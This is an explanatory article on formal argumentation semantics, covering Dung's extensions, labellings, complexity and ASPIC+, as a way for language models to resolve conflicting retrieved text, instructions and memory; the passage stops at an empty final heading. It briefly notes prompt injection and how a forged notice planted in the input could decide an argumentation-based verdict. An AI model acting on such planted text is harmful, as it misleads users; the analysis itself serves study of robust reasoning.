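# Formal argumentation semantics as a basis for how language models resolve conflicting context

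## Contradictory context and what a rule for it must settle

Formal argumentation semantics is a family of mathematical methods for deciding what to accept when the available information conflicts. The methods treat pieces of information as arguments, record which arguments attack which, and pick out sets of arguments that someone could reasonably accept together. Their standard form dates from the 1990s, long before large language models, but the same problem arises with these models. People give a model emails, search results, database records and instructions from several parties, and they expect a usable answer even when the material contradicts itself or what the model learned in training. Argumentation is one candidate for a rule to handle such conflicts. The main rivals are belief revision, which studies how a consistent body of beliefs should change when new information contradicts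 it; paraconsistent logic, which lets people reason from contradictory premises without having to accept every statement as a conclusion; and the weighing of sources by their reliability.

### Where the contradictions come from

A language model can draw on two sources of information. One is parametric knowledge, or memory, which training stores in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The other is the context, which is everything in the input when the model answers. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a survey whose terms later papers use, counts the user's prompt, the earlier conversation, web documents and tool output as context. A knowledge conflict is a contradiction among the pieces of information a model could use to answer, and the survey classifies these conflicts by whether each side comes from memory or context.

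A context–memory conflict is a contradiction between the text a model is given and what it learned in training. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) give an example from football. Argentina were men's world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model whose training data end before that match will have learned that Argentina are champions, so a user who pastes in the result creates a conflict. The model should follow the context here but not, as the researchers point out, when the new text is false and an attacker has planted it in the input to steer the model (prompt injection).

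Xu and colleagues trace context–memory conflict to these same two causes, facts that have changed since training and misinformation in the input. In both cases the context contradicts the model's memory, but the model should believe the context in the first case and its memory in the second. The survey objects that existing remedies work against each other, since some push models to follow the context and others push them to distrust it, and that neither kind checks which cause is at work. So a rule phrased only in terms of context and memory, such as "always believe the document", will fail in some cases.

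Many of these conflicts arise in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a search component fetches documents for the question and adds them to the model's input to help it answer. Developers use RAG because retraining a model every time the world changes costs too much. RAG supplies the new fact without changing the model's parameters, which still encode the old one. Xu and colleagues therefore regard some conflict with memory as inevitable.

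Retrieval also produces inter-context conflict, a contradiction between pieces of text in the input. A search on a changing subject can easily return last year's page next to this year's. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) singles out news as a field where this happens. How often it happens in general is less clear. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) describes a comparison between documents retrieved for real fact-checking and the artificial test sets that most researchers use, which found that knowledge conflicts were rare in the real documents. Such conflicts are probably less common in ordinary search-backed answers than the volume of research on them suggests.

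Instructions can conflict too. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) considers agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. In one example, a user tells an agent to deploy an application. A saved note about the user's preferences gives one server address, and the developer's procedure file gives another. (Developers call saved notes "memory", but they are text in the input, so the conflict is inter-context.) The usual remedy is an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's instructions above the user's and the user's above tool outputs. Pandey argues that the note and the file typically arrive in the same part of the input with no label of rank, and that always ranking one above the other would work poorly. An agent that always follows the file becomes rigid, while one that always follows the note may skip a security patch because the user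 once did things differently.

Pandey also separates conflicts about what is true from conflicts about what to do. Suppose the note forbids database changes without the user's approval and the file requires them to be made automatically. Someone has to decide whose wishes count, because no further fact about databases will settle the conflict. The theories discussed here are mostly about what to accept as true, so they need an extra premise about authority to resolve conflicts between commands.

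The remaining kind is intra-memory conflict, in which the model gives different answers to differently worded versions of the same question. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) attributes this mainly to contradictions in the training data. Xu and colleagues add two further causes: randomness in how a model picks its next word, and attempts to edit single facts in its parameters. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) extends the notion of knowledge conflict to disagreements between separate models and between the visual and textual parts of one model. Intra-memory conflict is the hardest kind to handle with a formal rule, because there are no two texts to compare until someone prompts the model to write out its conflicting answers.

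### Why classical logic gives no guidance

Classical logic, the logic of mathematics textbooks, rules that a statement *p* and its denial not-*p* cannot both be true. It is worse than useless to someone who has been given both, because every statement follows from the pair. For example, if *p* is "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" and the input contains both *p* and not-*p*, then any statement *q* follows, such as "the Moon is made of glass".

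1. The input contains *p*, so assert *p*.
2. From *p*, infer "*p* or *q*", since an "or" statement is true as soon as one of its parts is.
3. The input also contains not-*p*, which rules out the first part of "*p* or *q*". Infer *q*.

Logicians call this result explosion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), William of Soissons found the argument in the twelfth century, though it is now named after the twentieth-century logician C. I. Lewis. Each step of the argument looks acceptable. Explosion is also a direct consequence of the classical definition of "follows from", under which a conclusion follows if no possible situation makes the premises true and the conclusion false. No situation makes both *p* and not-*p* true, so no conclusion drawn from them can have a counterexample.

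Classical logic is no help in judging what a language model says in response to contradictory input, because every statement follows from a contradiction. "Warsaw", "London" and "Lima" all follow equally well as the capital of Poland, and so do their denials. The model is not a theorem prover and will not start asserting arbitrary claims, but classical logic gives no basis for preferring one of its answers to another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* illustrates the same problem in people with David Hume, who confessed in 1740 that he could neither correct his opinions nor reconcile them. A classical logician could tell him only what he already knew, that at least one of the opinions was wrong.

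Cleaning up the data first helps only partly. The Stanford entry describes a computer that holds inconsistent records because clerks made mistakes or because the records came from several sources. The logician Nuel Belnap addressed this case with a logic of four truth values. No general algorithm finds every contradiction in such a store, so an unnoticed one could still generate spurious answers.

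Classical logic also fits the problem badly because it is monotonic, which means that a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. People who hear that Tweety is a bird conclude that Tweety flies, but they take it back on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Reasoning whose conclusions may be withdrawn in this way, when new information arrives, is called defeasible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* defines it as reasoning that is rationally compelling without being deductively valid, and traces its study back to Aristotle, who saw that practical life relies on generalisations that hold only for the most part. Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, uses perception as an example: a wall's looking grey is a good reason to think it is grey, although perception is fallible. Similarly, a wall's looking red is a reason to think it is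 red, until one learns that all the light in the room is red. Logics that allow conclusions to be withdrawn are called non-monotonic, and argumentation semantics developed in the study of such logics.

### The library example

Someone asks a model when a library closes. A search component fetches four texts and places them in the input.

- Passage A, from a printed guide: the library closes at 5.
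- Passage B, from a web page: the library closes at 8.
- Passage C, a notice from the library: that web page is out of date.
- Passage D, a later notice from the library: notice C is withdrawn.

The question is: when does it close?

### What a rule must settle

A rule must first define what counts as a conflict. Passages A and B contradict each other only if they concern the same days and the library has a single closing time on those days. Both conditions are assumed to hold here. Such conditions are seldom guaranteed in real texts, or even in the conflicts that researchers construct for experiments. In *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) created conflicts largely by swapping names and dates in short passages. They acknowledge that a swap can fail to produce a conflict, for instance when several people hold the title of chief scientist.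 Their human checkers found a perfectly clear conflict in 96% of the cases for one task, but in only 83.5% for another that asked about a specific detail.

*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) divides conflicts within the context into six types: misinformation, inferential, temporal, granularity, perspective and ambiguity. Texts that differ in granularity, in the ordinary sense of the word, could both be true, as when one places the library in Scotland and another places it in Edinburgh. A rule that treated every such pair as a contradiction would discard good information.

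Some conflicts appear only when three documents are read together. Gokul and colleagues define a conditional contradiction as one in which two documents are compatible until a third makes them mutually exclusive. For example, a report that a minister was in Paris on Monday morning is compatible with a report that the minister was in London that night, until a third report places the minister in a single city all Monday. With 20 documents, there are 190 pairs to check and 1,140 triples. Expert annotators found a conflict in only 17 of 40 machine-written examples. Gokul and colleagues attribute this to the subtlety of the contradictions, but it could as easily mean that some of the triples contained none. The first two documents in the example they print are identical word for word, which adds to this doubt.

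Passage C gives no closing time, so it contradicts neither A nor B about the hours, but it clearly bears on whether to believe B. A rule that checked only for incompatible closing times would miss it.

The rule must then decide which side prevails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) collects several principles that logicians and lawyers use. More specific information beats more general information, which is why the penguin rule beats the bird rule. A reliable source beats an unreliable one. In law, a later statute overrides an earlier one, and a higher authority overrides a lower one. These principles can conflict, as when a junior official issues a notice that contradicts an earlier one from a senior official, so the rule must also rank the principles.

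The right principle also depends on the kind of fact. Augenstein distinguishes static facts, facts that change over time, and disputable facts, on which the answer varies with the viewpoint. A newer date is a good reason to prefer one source on a closing time, but a poor one on the boiling point of water, and it is nearly irrelevant to whether a novel is good. The right principle depends on the task too. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze object to the assumption in earlier work on context–memory conflict that a model should always rely on the passage it is given. Someone who asks for a summary of a passage wants its contents, errors included, but someone checking a train time needs the correct time even if the passage is wrong.

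Sometimes neither side should prevail, and a rule must specify when to withhold an answer. Wang and colleagues propose that, instead of refusing, the model should notice the conflict, locate it, give a separate answer for each side and let the user choose. This respects the user, but applied without exception it would present a thoroughly discredited source as equal to a sound one. The problem is harder when neither side defeats the other, and logicians have a standard example: Quakers are generally pacifists, Republicans generally are not, and Richard Nixon was both. A sceptical reasoner draws no conclusion about Nixon's pacifism, while a credulous reasoner may accept either conclusion, which is useful when someone has to pick one and act.

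A rule can also withhold judgment on a disputed point and still accept a conclusion that both sides support. Suppose that pacifists tend to be politically engaged and so do their opponents. Both lines of reasoning then lead to the conclusion that Nixon was political, though each relies on a step that the other denies. The philosopher John Horty holds that such a conclusion is acceptable when the benefit of drawing it is large compared with the harm of being wrong, and should be avoided as errors become more harmful. If Horty is right, no rule can use the texts alone to set the threshold for answering.

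Finally, a rule must determine what happens when support is withdrawn. In passage D the library retracts a notice that had counted against the web page, so the rule must settle whether the page regains whatever standing it had before. A system that deleted passage B on reading passage C could not consider this, because B would be gone. The model receives all four passages together, so it may have to withdraw a conclusion after thinking harder about information it already has. The Stanford entry on non-monotonic logic distinguishes this from withdrawing a conclusion because of new information.

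A rule must also settle which other conclusions to give up when one fails. Penguins are an exception to the rule that birds fly, and a very cautious reasoner would therefore not conclude that they have wings either. Logicians call this loss of harmless conclusions the drowning problem. The same issue arises with a web page that lists the wrong hours, because its telephone number may still be right.

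### Three uses of a formal theory

A theory that settled all of this could serve a language model in three ways, each with a different test. First, people could use it as a standard for judging answers or marking a benchmark. Its verdicts would have to be right, but the model would not need to reach its answers by the same route. The Stanford entry notes that some non-monotonic logics aim to set norms for good reasoning, while others aim to describe how people in fact reason. Even an accurate description of how people reason would not by itself supply a standard.

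Alternatively, developers could run the theory in a separate program that takes in the arguments and their conflicts, computes which arguments to accept and returns the result to the model. This requires correct input as well as a correct theory, and someone or something must produce that input from the four library texts. If the model does this and misses the link between notice C and the web page, the program will apply the theory correctly to incomplete input.

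Developers could also train a model to give the theory's verdicts unaided, using many examples labeled with those verdicts. Success would depend on whether the model still did so on texts unlike the examples.

A theory may succeed in one of these roles and fail in another. It can be an excellent standard but useless as a procedure if nobody can reliably translate ordinary prose into its terms. A model trained on the output of a program that gets every case right may still learn a shortcut, such as accepting whichever notice comes last. A theory that sometimes gives the wrong verdict would fail as a standard, but it might still be worth training on if the model's existing habits were worse. They may well be, because Xu and colleagues found no definite rule for whether models rely on the context or on memory.

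## Argumentation: accepting arguments that defend themselves

Argumentation resolves a conflict by determining which arguments survive the objections to them. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung gave this idea its standard mathematical form in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995). He started from the saying that whoever has the last word laughs best, and set out to define what having the last word means when many arguments attack one another.

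The theory begins with an argumentation framework, a pair (*AR*, *attacks*). *AR* is a set of arguments, and *attacks* ⊆ *AR* × *AR* is the set of ordered pairs (*X*, *Y*) such that *X* attacks *Y*. Dung ignores everything else about the arguments, including their content, so someone has to read the texts and work out the attacks before applying the theory.

In the library example, each passage can serve as an argument. Passages A (the library closes at 5) and B (it closes at 8) attack each other because the times are incompatible. Passage C, a notice, attacks B because it gives a reason to distrust the web page, and D attacks C because it withdraws the notice. With all four passages, *attacks* = {(A, B), (B, A), (C, B), (D, C)}.

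### Why consistency is not enough

A set of arguments *S* is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member, that is, if no *X* and *Y* in *S* have (*X*, *Y*) ∈ *attacks*. Any sensible position should meet this condition, but it is too weak by itself because it allows unanswered attacks from outside the set. For example, the set {B} is conflict-free because B does not attack itself, but passage C attacks B and nothing in the set attacks C. Someone who accepted only B would be trusting a page that the library has disowned, and would have no reply when shown the notice.

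Dung therefore also requires a set to defend its members. A set *S* defends an argument *X* if *S* attacks every attacker of *X*, that is, if for every *Y* with (*Y*, *X*) ∈ *attacks*, some *Z* in *S* has (*Z*, *Y*) ∈ *attacks*. Dung calls such an *X* "acceptable with respect to" *S*. A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. With passages A, B and C, the conflict-free sets are ∅, {A}, {B}, {C} and {A, C}, and all of them except {B} are admissible. {A} is admissible because A attacks B back.

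The two conditions together rule out many sets of arguments. Gaggl, Linsbichler and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Results of the Second International Competition on Computational Models*, work through a framework of eight arguments, which has 256 possible sets. Only 22 of them are conflict-free, and only 8 are admissible.

Dung's "fundamental lemma" shows that if an admissible set *S* defends an argument *X*, then *S* remains admissible when *X* is added. Suppose adding *X* created a conflict. If *X* attacked a member of *S*, then *S* would have to attack *X*, because *S* defends its members. If *X* attacked itself, *S* would have to attack *X* in order to defend it. Any conflict would therefore involve a member of *S* attacking *X*. But *S* defends *X*, so *S* must attack that member too, which is impossible because *S* is conflict-free.

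### Four kinds of extension

The empty set is always admissible, so admissibility alone permits someone to accept nothing. Dung's semantics are different rules for how much to accept. He states them with a characteristic function *F*, which maps a set of arguments to all the arguments it defends: *F*(*S*) = {*X* : *S* defends *X*}. A conflict-free set *S* is admissible exactly when *S* ⊆ *F*(*S*).

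- A **complete extension** is a conflict-free set that contains exactly the arguments it defends: *E* = *F*(*E*). It suits someone who believes everything they can defend.
- The **grounded extension** is the smallest set for which *E* = *F*(*E*). Every framework has exactly one, though it may be empty.
- A **preferred extension** is an admissible set that cannot be enlarged and stay admissible. Every framework has at least one.
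- A **stable extension** is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it, so *E* = {*X* : *E* does not attack *X*}. Some frameworks have none.

Every stable extension is preferred, and every preferred extension is complete. The grounded extension contains only arguments that belong to every complete extension.

In a finite framework, applying *F* repeatedly, starting from the empty set, produces the grounded extension. *F*(∅) contains just the arguments that have no attackers, since the empty set has no arguments to counter an attack. Applying *F* again adds whatever those arguments defend. Adding arguments to a set never reduces what it defends, so the result can only grow, and the process stops when a step adds nothing.

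With A and B alone, each argument has an attacker, so *F*(∅) = ∅. The process stops there, and the grounded extension is empty. There are two preferred extensions, {A} and {B}, because each argument defends itself by attacking the other. Dung gives the same analysis of the Nixon example.

Adding notice C resolves the conflict. C has no attackers, so *F*(∅) = {C}. C attacks B, which is A's only attacker, so *F*({C}) = {A, C}. Applying *F* again changes nothing, so the grounded extension is {A, C}, and the library closes at 5. Dung's opening example has the same structure. Two people from warring countries blame each other's government for blocking talks by refusing recognition, until one of them justifies their own side's refusal.

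With notice D, the process starts from D, the only argument without an attacker. D attacks C but does not resolve the conflict between A and B, so *F*({D}) = {D} and the process stops.

| Passages | Grounded extension | Preferred extensions | Closing time on the grounded view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | ∅ | {A} and {B} | undecided |
| A, B, C | {A, C} | {A, C} | 5 |
| A, B, C, D | {D} | {D, A} and {D, B} | undecided |

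### Labels and reinstatement

The grounded extension {D} omits both C and B, but for different reasons. D defeats C outright, while B is still in contention with A. Caminada, in *On the Issue of Reinstatement in Argumentation*, keeps this difference visible by giving every argument one of three labels:

- an argument is IN if and only if all its attackers are OUT;
- it is OUT if and only if at least one attacker is IN;
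- otherwise it is UNDEC, for undecided.

Caminada proves that the labellings which obey these rules match the complete extensions one to one, with the IN arguments forming the extension. The other semantics then differ in which labellings they select. The one with the most UNDEC arguments gives the grounded extension, those with as many IN arguments as possible give the preferred extensions, and those with no UNDEC arguments give the stable extensions. ("Most" and "as many as possible" refer to sets that no rival labelling strictly contains, not to head counts.)

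Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, in *An introduction to argumentation semantics*, describe a simple way to find the grounded labelling. The method labels unattacked arguments IN and everything they attack OUT, then repeats the step, ignoring the OUT arguments. Any arguments left at the end are UNDEC. On the four library passages, D becomes IN and C becomes OUT. A and B attack each other, so both end as UNDEC. A model could use these labels to answer that the library withdrew notice C and that the two stated closing times remain in dispute, which is more useful than a bare refusal.

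When the library withdraws its notice, the web page regains only the standing it had before the notice. B was UNDEC before C arrived, C made it OUT, and D makes it UNDEC again. This is called reinstatement, in which an attacked argument recovers when its attackers are themselves defeated. Without the printed guide, the same withdrawal would make B IN, and the accepted closing time would be 8.

Horty disputes reinstatement in *Argument construction and reinstatement in logics for defeasible reasoning* (2001), a critique of two logics designed for legal reasoning. A variant of the library case shows why someone might doubt it. Suppose the library withdrew notice C because it had been posted under the wrong letterhead. That would be a poor reason to trust the web page again, since the page might still be out of date. Defenders of reinstatement reply that such examples depend on extra information,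 which belongs in the framework as a further argument. On this view, the letterhead explanation shows that D attacks the notice's form but not its content, so D was never the kind of attack that reinstatement requires. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the verdict depend heavily on how well someone has identified the attacks.

All four of Dung's semantics accept an argument that has no attackers, regardless of who wrote it. If someone inserted a forged withdrawal notice into the input, it could therefore take the role of D, and the theory would treat it as decisive unless another argument attacked it.

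### Sceptical and credulous acceptance

When there are several extensions, an argument may belong to only some of them. An argument is credulously accepted under a semantics if it belongs to at least one extension, and sceptically accepted if it belongs to all of them. With all four passages, A and B are credulously accepted under preferred semantics, but only D is sceptically accepted. Credulous acceptance is a poor basis for stating facts, because it would let a model assert both closing times. It suits questions such as whether a position is defensible at all.

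In this example, sceptical preferred acceptance gives the same result as the grounded extension. The two can differ over a conclusion that both sides of a dispute support, such as Nixon's being political. Suppose the library opened in the morning, and a user with only passages A and B asks whether it is open at 4 in the afternoon. The answer yes holds in each preferred extension, but the grounded extension is empty and supports no answer. Answering yes seems more sensible here, and most people would do so.

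Caminada, discussing a similar case, is less sure. Preferred semantics gives this verdict because it excludes the complete labelling that leaves both arguments undecided. Caminada sees nothing unreasonable in that labelling. The only ground for excluding it is that it accepts fewer arguments than it could, which he finds weak. In the library example, this labelling represents the possibility that both the guide and the web page may be wrong. How seriously to take that possibility depends on the quality of the sources, which the attack graph does not represent.

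### Odd cycles and missing stable extensions

Cycles of attack cause most of the difficulties in the theory, and the outcome depends on their length. Suppose website P calls Q unreliable, Q calls R unreliable, and R calls P unreliable. Each conflict-free set contains at most one site. {P} cannot defend itself, because R attacks P and P attacks only Q. The same is true of {Q} and {R}, so the empty set is the only admissible set. A ring of four sites, however, has two preferred extensions, each containing two opposite sites.

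Baroni and colleagues report that the philosopher John Pollock considered this unequal treatment of odd and even cycles a problem. But there is a reason to treat them differently. In the ring of four, a reader can trust the first and third sites and distrust the other two without contradiction. In the ring of three, trusting P means dismissing Q, which removes the only objection to R, and R says not to trust P. An alternative called CF2 semantics treats the two rings alike and allows {P}, {Q} or {R}. However, it gives up admissibility, so someone who accepts {P} has no answer to R's objection, as with {B} earlier. For a factual question, trusting none of the three sites seems better.

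Stable semantics fares worse because a ring of three has no stable extension. Every conflict-free set leaves out at least one site that it does not attack. If the three conflicting websites appear in the same input as the library passages, the whole framework has no stable extension, even if the websites disagree about restaurants. Gaggl and colleagues note that every argument then counts as sceptically accepted, because no extension omits it. Under that convention, a model would have to accept both that the library closes at 5 and that it closes at 8. This is much like explosion in classical logic, and it makes sceptical stable semantics a bad choice for mixed material.

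Dung holds that a correctly built framework can lack a stable extension, because the problem may lie in the situation it represents. In his matchmaking example, two people love each other and three others form a love triangle. No stable match exists for anyone in the triangle, but the couple is stable, and the single preferred extension contains just that couple. Caminada's semi-stable semantics is another option for such frameworks. It selects complete labellings with as few UNDEC arguments as possible, and it agrees with stable semantics wherever stable extensions exist.

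Stable and semi-stable semantics can agree on an odd result. Baroni and colleagues give a framework in which A and B attack each other, B also attacks C, and C attacks D, which attacks E, which attacks C. The preferred extensions are {A} and {B, D}. Only {B, D} is stable, because accepting B breaks the cycle. Both semantics therefore accept B over A only because B also attacks an argument in a separate dispute.

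Dung left open the problem of self-attacking arguments. In his example, A attacks both itself and B. The only preferred extension is empty, although one might think that A discredits itself and should not affect whether B is accepted. Similarly, a web page might state that every page on its site, including itself, is wrong. Nobody could accept that page, but under Dung's semantics it would still prevent the site's other pages from being accepted, unless an accepted argument attacked it. Baroni and colleagues describe an alternative, stage semantics, which ignores the self-attacker and accepts B, but in other cases permits rejecting an argument that has no attackers.

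### When the choice of semantics does not matter

These disputes arise only when attacks form cycles. Dung proves that every well-founded framework, meaning one without an infinite chain of arguments each attacking the one before, has exactly one complete extension, which is also grounded, preferred and stable. A finite framework is well-founded exactly when its attacks form no cycle.

For finite frameworks, this follows from the labelling procedure. At least one argument must be unattacked, because otherwise tracing attackers backwards would eventually lead to an argument already visited, which would form a cycle. The procedure labels the unattacked arguments IN and their targets OUT, then sets all of these aside. The remaining arguments still contain no cycle, so some of them are now unattacked, and the procedure repeats until every argument is labelled. Each step is forced, so no other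 complete labelling is possible.

The choice of semantics can therefore matter only where there are cycles, and even then the semantics may agree. Passages A and B form a cycle, but C breaks it, so all four semantics give the same result. A chain of notices that each correct the previous one has no cycle, so the theory gives only one verdict. Two texts that contradict each other, however, form a cycle unless there is a reason to treat one attack as unsuccessful. Direct contradiction is the most familiar kind of knowledge conflict, so anyone applying the theory to language models has to choose a semantics and defend the choice.

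### How hard the semantics are to compute

The semantics also differ in how much computation it takes to decide whether a given argument is acceptable in a finite framework. The table gives the results that Gaggl and colleagues collected.

| Semantics | Is it in some extension? | Is it in every extension? |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | P-complete | P-complete |
| Preferred | NP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
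| Stable | NP-complete | coNP-complete |

P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Grounded acceptance is in P because each round of the labelling procedure takes polynomial time and there are at most as many rounds as arguments. A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest in that class.

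NP contains the problems for which a program can check evidence for a yes answer in polynomial time. For credulous preferred acceptance, that evidence is an admissible set containing the argument. The set need not be a preferred extension, because every admissible set is contained in one. Checking the set is easy, but finding it may require a search, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for NP-complete problems.

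Sceptical preferred acceptance is harder to decide, because refuting it requires a preferred extension that lacks the argument, and confirming that a set is preferred means ruling out every larger admissible set. Dunne and Bench-Capon (2002), in *Coherence in Finite Argument Systems*, prove that the problem is complete for Π₂ᵖ, a class at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Problems in this class have the form "for every *x* there is a *y* such that", with a quick test once *x* and *y* are given. They also prove that deciding whether a framework's preferred and stable extensions coincide is equally hard, so checking first whether the choice between them matters does not save work. The extra difficulty also appears in infinite frameworks. *Complexity of Grounded Semantics and Preferred Semantics in Finitary Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) shows that describing sceptical preferred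 acceptance requires quantifying over whole infinite paths, while quantifying over numbers is enough for the problems before it.

These are worst-case results, and they matter little for small inputs. With four passages about a library, a program need only examine 16 sets, and even 20 arguments give about a million, which a computer can go through quickly. Long inputs can yield hundreds of arguments, which give too many sets to check one by one. Specialised programs exist for such inputs, and 18 entered the first international competition for argumentation solvers in 2015. The second competition, in 2017, gave one point for a correct answer and deducted five for a wrong one.

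### How general the theory is

Dung claims that several older ways of reasoning with exceptions are special cases of argumentation. One is Raymond Reiter's default logic, whose rules have the form "if *p* holds, and it is consistent to assume *j*, conclude *w*". Dung builds arguments from these rules, and one argument attacks another if its conclusion contradicts something the other assumes. Dung proves that Reiter's solutions correspond exactly to the stable extensions. Another special case is logic programming, in which a program treats any statement it cannot derive as false. The program's stable models correspond to stable extensions, and its well-founded model corresponds to the grounded extension.

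Dung also argues that his theory improves on default logic. For example, a default theory might contain the fact *q* and a single rule that concludes *p* if it is consistent to assume not-*p*. Applying the rule contradicts the assumption that allowed it, and the theory has no solution in Reiter's sense. This blocks the usual way of concluding *q*, even though *q* has nothing to do with the rule. In Dung's theory, the preferred extension still supports *q*.

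The translation works in the other direction too. Dung expresses the selection of arguments as a logic program with two rules, whatever the arguments are about:

1. An argument is acceptable if it is not defeated.
2. An argument is defeated if an acceptable argument attacks it.

A framework's ability to reproduce the conclusions of many logics gives little reason by itself to prefer any one of those conclusions. In *On the links between argumentation-based reasoning and nonmonotonic reasoning*, Li, Oren and Parsons (2016) tested ASPIC+, a formalism that builds arguments from premises and rules and then applies Dung's semantics, against a standard list of conditions for reasoning with exceptions. One condition is that adding an existing conclusion to the premises should not remove any other conclusion. ASPIC+ does not satisfy the full list, which makes it weaker than the weakest system that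 the list's creators thought worth considering. Li and colleagues hold that this weakness is what enables ASPIC+ to reproduce so many other systems.

### The case for using it

The best argument for the theory is that it replaces a collection of habits with one explicit, two-sentence rule for when to accept an argument. The same rule covers retracted notices, disputed facts and exceptions to generalisations. It applies both to claims from documents and to claims from a model's memory, provided that someone writes the remembered claims down as arguments.

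The result does not depend on the order of the passages either. Under the principle that Baroni and colleagues call language independence, two frameworks with the same pattern of attacks must receive the same verdicts, whatever the content of their arguments. Shuffling the four library passages leaves the graph unchanged, so it cannot change the answer. Dates can still matter, but only as an explicit reason for deciding that D attacks C and not the reverse. The guarantee covers only the step from graph to verdict, so if a language model draws the graph, the order of the passages could still affect which attacks it finds.

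Supporters can also specify exactly when to withhold judgment. An argument is undecided (UNDEC) when none of its attackers is accepted but at least one has not been rejected. The grounded extension accepts only the arguments that every complete extension accepts. This gives "the sources disagree" a definite meaning and distinguishes an unresolved dispute from a rejected claim.

Finally, anyone can inspect the reasons. Baroni and colleagues start from the principle that every accepted or rejected argument should be explainable by the arguments connected to it. In the library example, C is OUT because D is IN, and D is IN because nothing attacks it. A user who disputes an attack can remove it and see what changes. A user who thinks D is a forgery can add an unattacked argument that D is forged, which makes D OUT, restores C and returns the closing time to 5.

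The same reliance on the graph leaves out information many people would want to use. If ten independent web pages said the library closes at 8 and only the printed guide said 5, with no notices either way, the grounded extension would still be empty. The preferred extensions would be the guide alone and the ten pages together, and Dung's definitions would not favour the ten.

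## Argumentation with content: attacks, preferences and numerical strength

Dung's framework can represent the fact that ten web pages agree, or that the guide is more reliable than the website, only if someone has already expressed that fact as an attack. Two families of theory add such information. Structured argumentation builds each argument from premises and rules, so the attacks follow from the content of the arguments. Quantitative argumentation gives each argument a number without analysing its content, and it lets arguments support as well as attack one another.

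### Building arguments from premises and rules

ASPIC+ is a widely used structured theory that grew out of a European research project of 2004–2007. Modgil and Prakken (2013), in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, call it a framework for specifying systems, because its users choose the language, the premises and the rules. The rules are of two kinds:

- A strict rule, written φ₁, …, φₙ → ψ, means that if all the φs hold, ψ holds without exception.
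- A defeasible rule, written φ₁, …, φₙ ⇒ ψ, means that the φs create a presumption in favour of ψ.

Premises are also either axioms, which cannot be challenged, or ordinary premises, which can. An argument is either a single premise or a rule applied to the conclusions of smaller arguments, called its subarguments.

The four library passages translate into four defeasible rules:

1. The guide gives 5 ⇒ the library closes at 5.
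2. The web page gives 8 ⇒ the library closes at 8.
3. Notice C calls the web page out of date ⇒ rule 2 does not apply.
4. A later notice withdraws C ⇒ rule 3 does not apply.

Two strict rules express the incompatibility of the times: "closes at 5 → does not close at 8" and "closes at 8 → does not close at 5".

An argument can attack another in three ways. It rebuts the other argument if it contradicts the conclusion of one of its defeasible steps. The arguments from the guide and the web page rebut each other. It undercuts the other argument if it concludes that a defeasible rule used in that argument does not apply. Notice C undercuts the argument from the web page because it removes the reason for believing the page, and the later notice undercuts C in the same way. An argument undermines another if it contradicts one of its ordinary premises. For example, someone could undermine the argument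 for 5 by pointing out that the retrieval software misread the guide, which actually gives 6.

These rules generate the same attacks as the hand-drawn graph of the four passages, but now each attack has a stated reason. A reader who doubts that notice C counts against the web page can see which rule to dispute.

Nobody can attack a strict step or its conclusion. If the premises of a deductively valid step are true, its conclusion must be true, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must challenge something earlier in the argument. An opponent who denies that the library is shut at 7 must attack the claim that it closes at 5, or the evidence for that claim.

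### When an attack succeeds

With only the guide and the web page, the two arguments still rebut each other, and the grounded extension contains neither closing time. ASPIC+ can break the tie with a preference ordering over arguments. It calls a successful attack a defeat and applies Dung's semantics to the defeats. A rebutting or undermining attack succeeds unless the attacker is strictly weaker than the subargument it contradicts. If the user ranks the guide's rule above the website's, only the guide's argument defeats the other, so the accepted closing time is 5. If the two rules are ranked equally or not ranked at all, each argument defeats the other.

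Undercutting attacks succeed regardless of the preference ranking. Modgil and Prakken's *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018) explains that an undercutter already expresses a preference for not drawing the inference. For example, red lighting undercuts the inference from looking red to being red, however reliable eyesight usually is. This suits the library's notice, but it also means that a forged notice would undercut the web page even if the user ranked notices last. Defending the web page would require a further argument against the forged notice itself, and preferences can affect whether that argument succeeds.

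Strength has to be compared at the point where two arguments conflict. Modgil and Prakken discuss an example in which an expert argues that a violin is a Stradivarius and therefore expensive, while a three-year-old says that it is not a Stradivarius. The child's attack on the expert's argument fails because the expert is more reliable. The final conclusion of the expert's argument is that the violin is expensive, which does not contradict the child, so a method that used only these two arguments would find no successful attack and accept both. ASPIC+ also includes the expert's subargument that the violin is a Stradivarius, which contradicts and defeats the child's claim.

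ASPIC+ does not supply the preferences, which might come from dates, legal rank or the reliability of sources. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, get them from a model that scores the credibility of each retrieved passage. In their method, Qlt-Arg, the more credible of two contradictory passages attacks the less credible one, so the graph has no cycles and all of Dung's semantics give the same result. However, if the two passages have equal scores, neither attacks the other. Both can then enter the grounded extension, whereas ASPIC+ would put neither in it, and the language model that writes the answer has to resolve the contradiction.

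### Last link or weakest link

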